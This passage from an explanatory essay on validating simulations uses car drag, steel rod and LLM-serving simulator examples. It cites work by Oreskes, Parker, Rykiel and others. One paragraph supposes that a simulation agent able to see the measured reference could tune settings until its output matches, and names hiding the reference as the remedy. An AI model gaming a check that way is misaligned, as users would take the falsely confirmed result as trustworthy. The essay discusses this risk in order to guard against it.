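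The interval includes errors smaller than 0.015, so the model could still be accurate enough, but that is not a reason to accept the result. If it were, an analyst could make almost any simulation acceptable by measuring less precisely, because that widens the interval.

A cautious user would accept a simulation only if the whole interval were within the tolerance. By that rule, even a simulated value of 0.300 would fail here, because the interval would still extend about 0.027 either side of zero. A finer mesh would hardly help, since removing all the numerical uncertainty lowers $u_{\text{val}}$ only to 0.0128. Even with perfect numerics and inputs, the interval would still extend 0.016 either side of zero, which is twice the measurement uncertainty. The engineer therefore needs a better measurement or a looser tolerance.

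The calculation also has no separate term for a misread request. Suppose the simulated drag force is 356 N. With the correct frontal area of 2.2 m², the drag coefficient is

$$\frac{356}{\tfrac12\times1.2\times30^2\times2.2}\approx0.300,$$

which matches the measurement. If the script used 2.0 m² instead, it would report 0.330. The entire difference of 0.030 would then come from the script, but the V&V 20 calculation would attribute it to the model. The input uncertainty doesn't cover such mistakes either. It allows for an air speed of 29.7 m/s instead of 30, but not for somebody typing 20. This is why inspecting the model and recalculating the output should come before the comparison.

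### How a measurement exposed a wrong rule

When a comparison fails, the user can find the cause by looking beyond the final number. *Simthesizer* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from August 2026. Its simulator predicts how fast a computer system can run a language model for many users, and a coding agent adds features to the simulator from plain-language requests.

In one trial, the agent added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens (words or pieces of words) and a large model checks them all at once. To check $K$ drafted tokens, the large model normally processes $K+1$ positions, because it also processes the last token already accepted. The agent's specification included this rule, but its code used $K+1$ positions only in the large model's final layer and $K$ in all the others.

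The simulator ran but assigned too little work to the large model. Its throughput (tokens produced per second) was 13.4 per cent higher than a real system's on the same workload. Kim and colleagues compare final throughput and also internal signals, such as queue length and which requests the system processes together. In this case, the specification and a record of the computation revealed the wrong rule. After the agent corrected it, total throughput was 4.7 per cent too low, and a separate measure of the difference from the real system was 6.7 per cent.

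Multiplying the original throughput by 0.88 would have matched the total even better, but the rule would still have been wrong. The agent's workflow includes a check for unexplained constants, which should discourage such a fix. The corrected simulator's results come from the same workload that revealed the mistake, so a new workload would be a stronger test.

Whether the remaining error is acceptable depends on which quantity the user needs. Kim and colleagues also tested the simulator before the agent had added any features. In one test, its throughput was within 5 per cent of the real system's and its median wait for the first token was within 0.2 per cent, but its mean wait was off by 22 per cent. That simulator might be accurate enough for deciding how many processors to buy, but not for checking whether a system will meet an average wait promised to customers.

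### When the reference misleads

Published results can be wrong. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that an agent reran calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about the methods in about 42 per cent of the papers, although it was told only to reproduce the results. Of these concerns, 97.7 per cent emerged only after the agent had run the calculations. For one paper, about a transistor made from a two-dimensional material, the agent ran calculations missing from the original and wrote a comment that revised the main conclusion.

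A concern is only a possible error, and the agent may have misread some of the papers. Even so, anyone who uses a published simulation as a reference should rerun at least part of it if they can.

A simulation can match a correct reference and still be wrong if its errors cancel. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, warn that there is often no way to know when errors have cancelled. The steel rod had the wrong conductivity (5) and the wrong length (0.1 m), but its heat flux was exactly right because the flux depends on conductivity divided by length, and that ratio was correct. Changing the plate temperatures would therefore not expose either mistake.

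The time the rod takes to settle would reveal the errors, because it is proportional to the rod's length squared divided by its conductivity if the density and heat capacity stay the same. The faulty rod would therefore settle ten times too fast. Comparing several quantities that depend on the inputs in different ways makes it less likely that errors will cancel in all of them.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if somebody adjusted the model to get it. Oreskes and colleagues describe how groundwater modellers commonly tune a model to half of the data and test it on the rest. The test usually goes badly, so they tune the model again, and the second half of the data is no longer an independent test. A simulation agent that can see the measured drag coefficient could do the same thing very quickly, changing the turbulence settings until the simulation gives 0.300. Hiding the reference from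 the agent, as in the flow benchmark, prevents this.

Several checks can also accept the same error if they all rely on one biased simulation, as Ko and Lin warn. In their tests, all four cases that reached the final human review passed, but two of those cases shared a single simulation. Ko and Lin recommend comparing the simulated positions, contacts and repair times with independent physical observations.

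Finally, the reference may describe different conditions. In ASME's example, someone using a traffic model to predict rush hour should test it with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning. Conditions can also change after the test. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that later checked the predictions of groundwater models. None of the models had predicted accurately, in some cases because the modellers had tuned them to a short period that did not cover the full range of natural conditions.

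### Recording what remains untested

The last step is to record which conditions the comparison covered. ASME calls these the validation domain and distinguishes them from the conditions in which people intend to use the model. If the engineer has measurements at 25 and 35 m/s, a prediction for 30 m/s falls between them. A prediction for a strong crosswind is outside the tested range, so agreement in a headwind gives it little support.

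Some uncertainty still applies when a model is put to a new use. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories call this "traveling" uncertainty. For example, doubts about the constants in a turbulence model would still matter for a different car, but the error in one wind-tunnel measurement would not, because it belongs to that experiment. Rykiel says that a model needs validating again if the context changes, although it remains valid for its original use.

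There may be no measurements of the real system, as with unreleased computer hardware. In such cases, Kim and colleagues' agent compares the simulator with published results and existing software. Its report separates decisions supported by evidence from the remaining assumptions and approximations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the simulator agrees with the real system.

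For the car, the record might show that the drag coefficient failed the 5 per cent requirement, that the wind-tunnel measurement was too uncertain to demonstrate that accuracy anyway, and that nobody tested crosswinds or the pressure on the rear window. A colleague who later wants to study the rear window would know the existing comparison is not enough.

### Why validation is not proof

Oreskes and colleagues argue that verifying or validating a model of a natural system is impossible. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true, which is much stronger than showing that a computer solved the given equations correctly. In their view, verification in this sense is possible only for a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated premises matters.

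A groundwater model is an open system. Nobody knows the properties of the rock at every point, and the equations average over the detail of individual pores. The measurements also depend on assumptions. If a prediction fails, it may be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the main theory or in one of these supporting assumptions.

A model can make a correct prediction and still be wrong. If it predicts a water level of 12 metres in a well, and the level is 12 metres, a different model might have predicted the same level. Inferring from the match that the model is correct is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only to some degree, and that numerous, varied observations confirm it more strongly.

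One reply is that validation is a weaker claim than this. For Rykiel, it means only that a model meets stated requirements in a stated context, which it can do even if its mechanism is wrong. Parker adds that scientists usually know from the start that a model is false in some respects, because it is deliberately simplified. She therefore thinks they should test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

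Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose for given users, methods and circumstances. Her example is a model that hurricane forecasters use to predict whether the sea will rise to hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. It could be adequate for this even if it were useless for predicting the height of individual waves.

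This is a good reply to the claim that validation is impossible, but it does not remove the uncertainty. Calling the model adequate for next year's hurricanes is a prediction about an open system, so past success cannot prove it. But the claim is narrow enough to test, and the forecasters know which errors matter.

Oreskes and colleagues partly anticipated this reply. They discuss researchers who wanted models of nuclear waste storage to be adequate for showing compliance with regulations, and object that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also ask who decides what is acceptable. The car engineer can reasonably decide this for their own design. When a simulation agent chooses the tolerance for its own result, that does not settle who should choose it, and for a nuclear waste site the people who live nearby also have a stake in the decision.

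The purpose can also change when a result passes to someone else. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for a purpose may not be a good standard when the people who generate data are not the ones who use it. Her example is from microbiome research, but an engineer who reuses another team's simulation could have the same problem. The original team cannot check the result against a purpose they don't know about, so the engineer has to check it against the requirements of the new use.

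Some questions about semantic misalignment have definite answers. Oreskes and colleagues accept that people can verify the closed mathematical parts of a model, and comparing an input file with a written specification is a similarly closed problem. Anyone can check whether the steel rod's file contains a conductivity of 50 or 5. The argument Oreskes and colleagues make applies to whether 50 is the right value for the engineer's actual rod, and whether the rod's sides really lose no heat.
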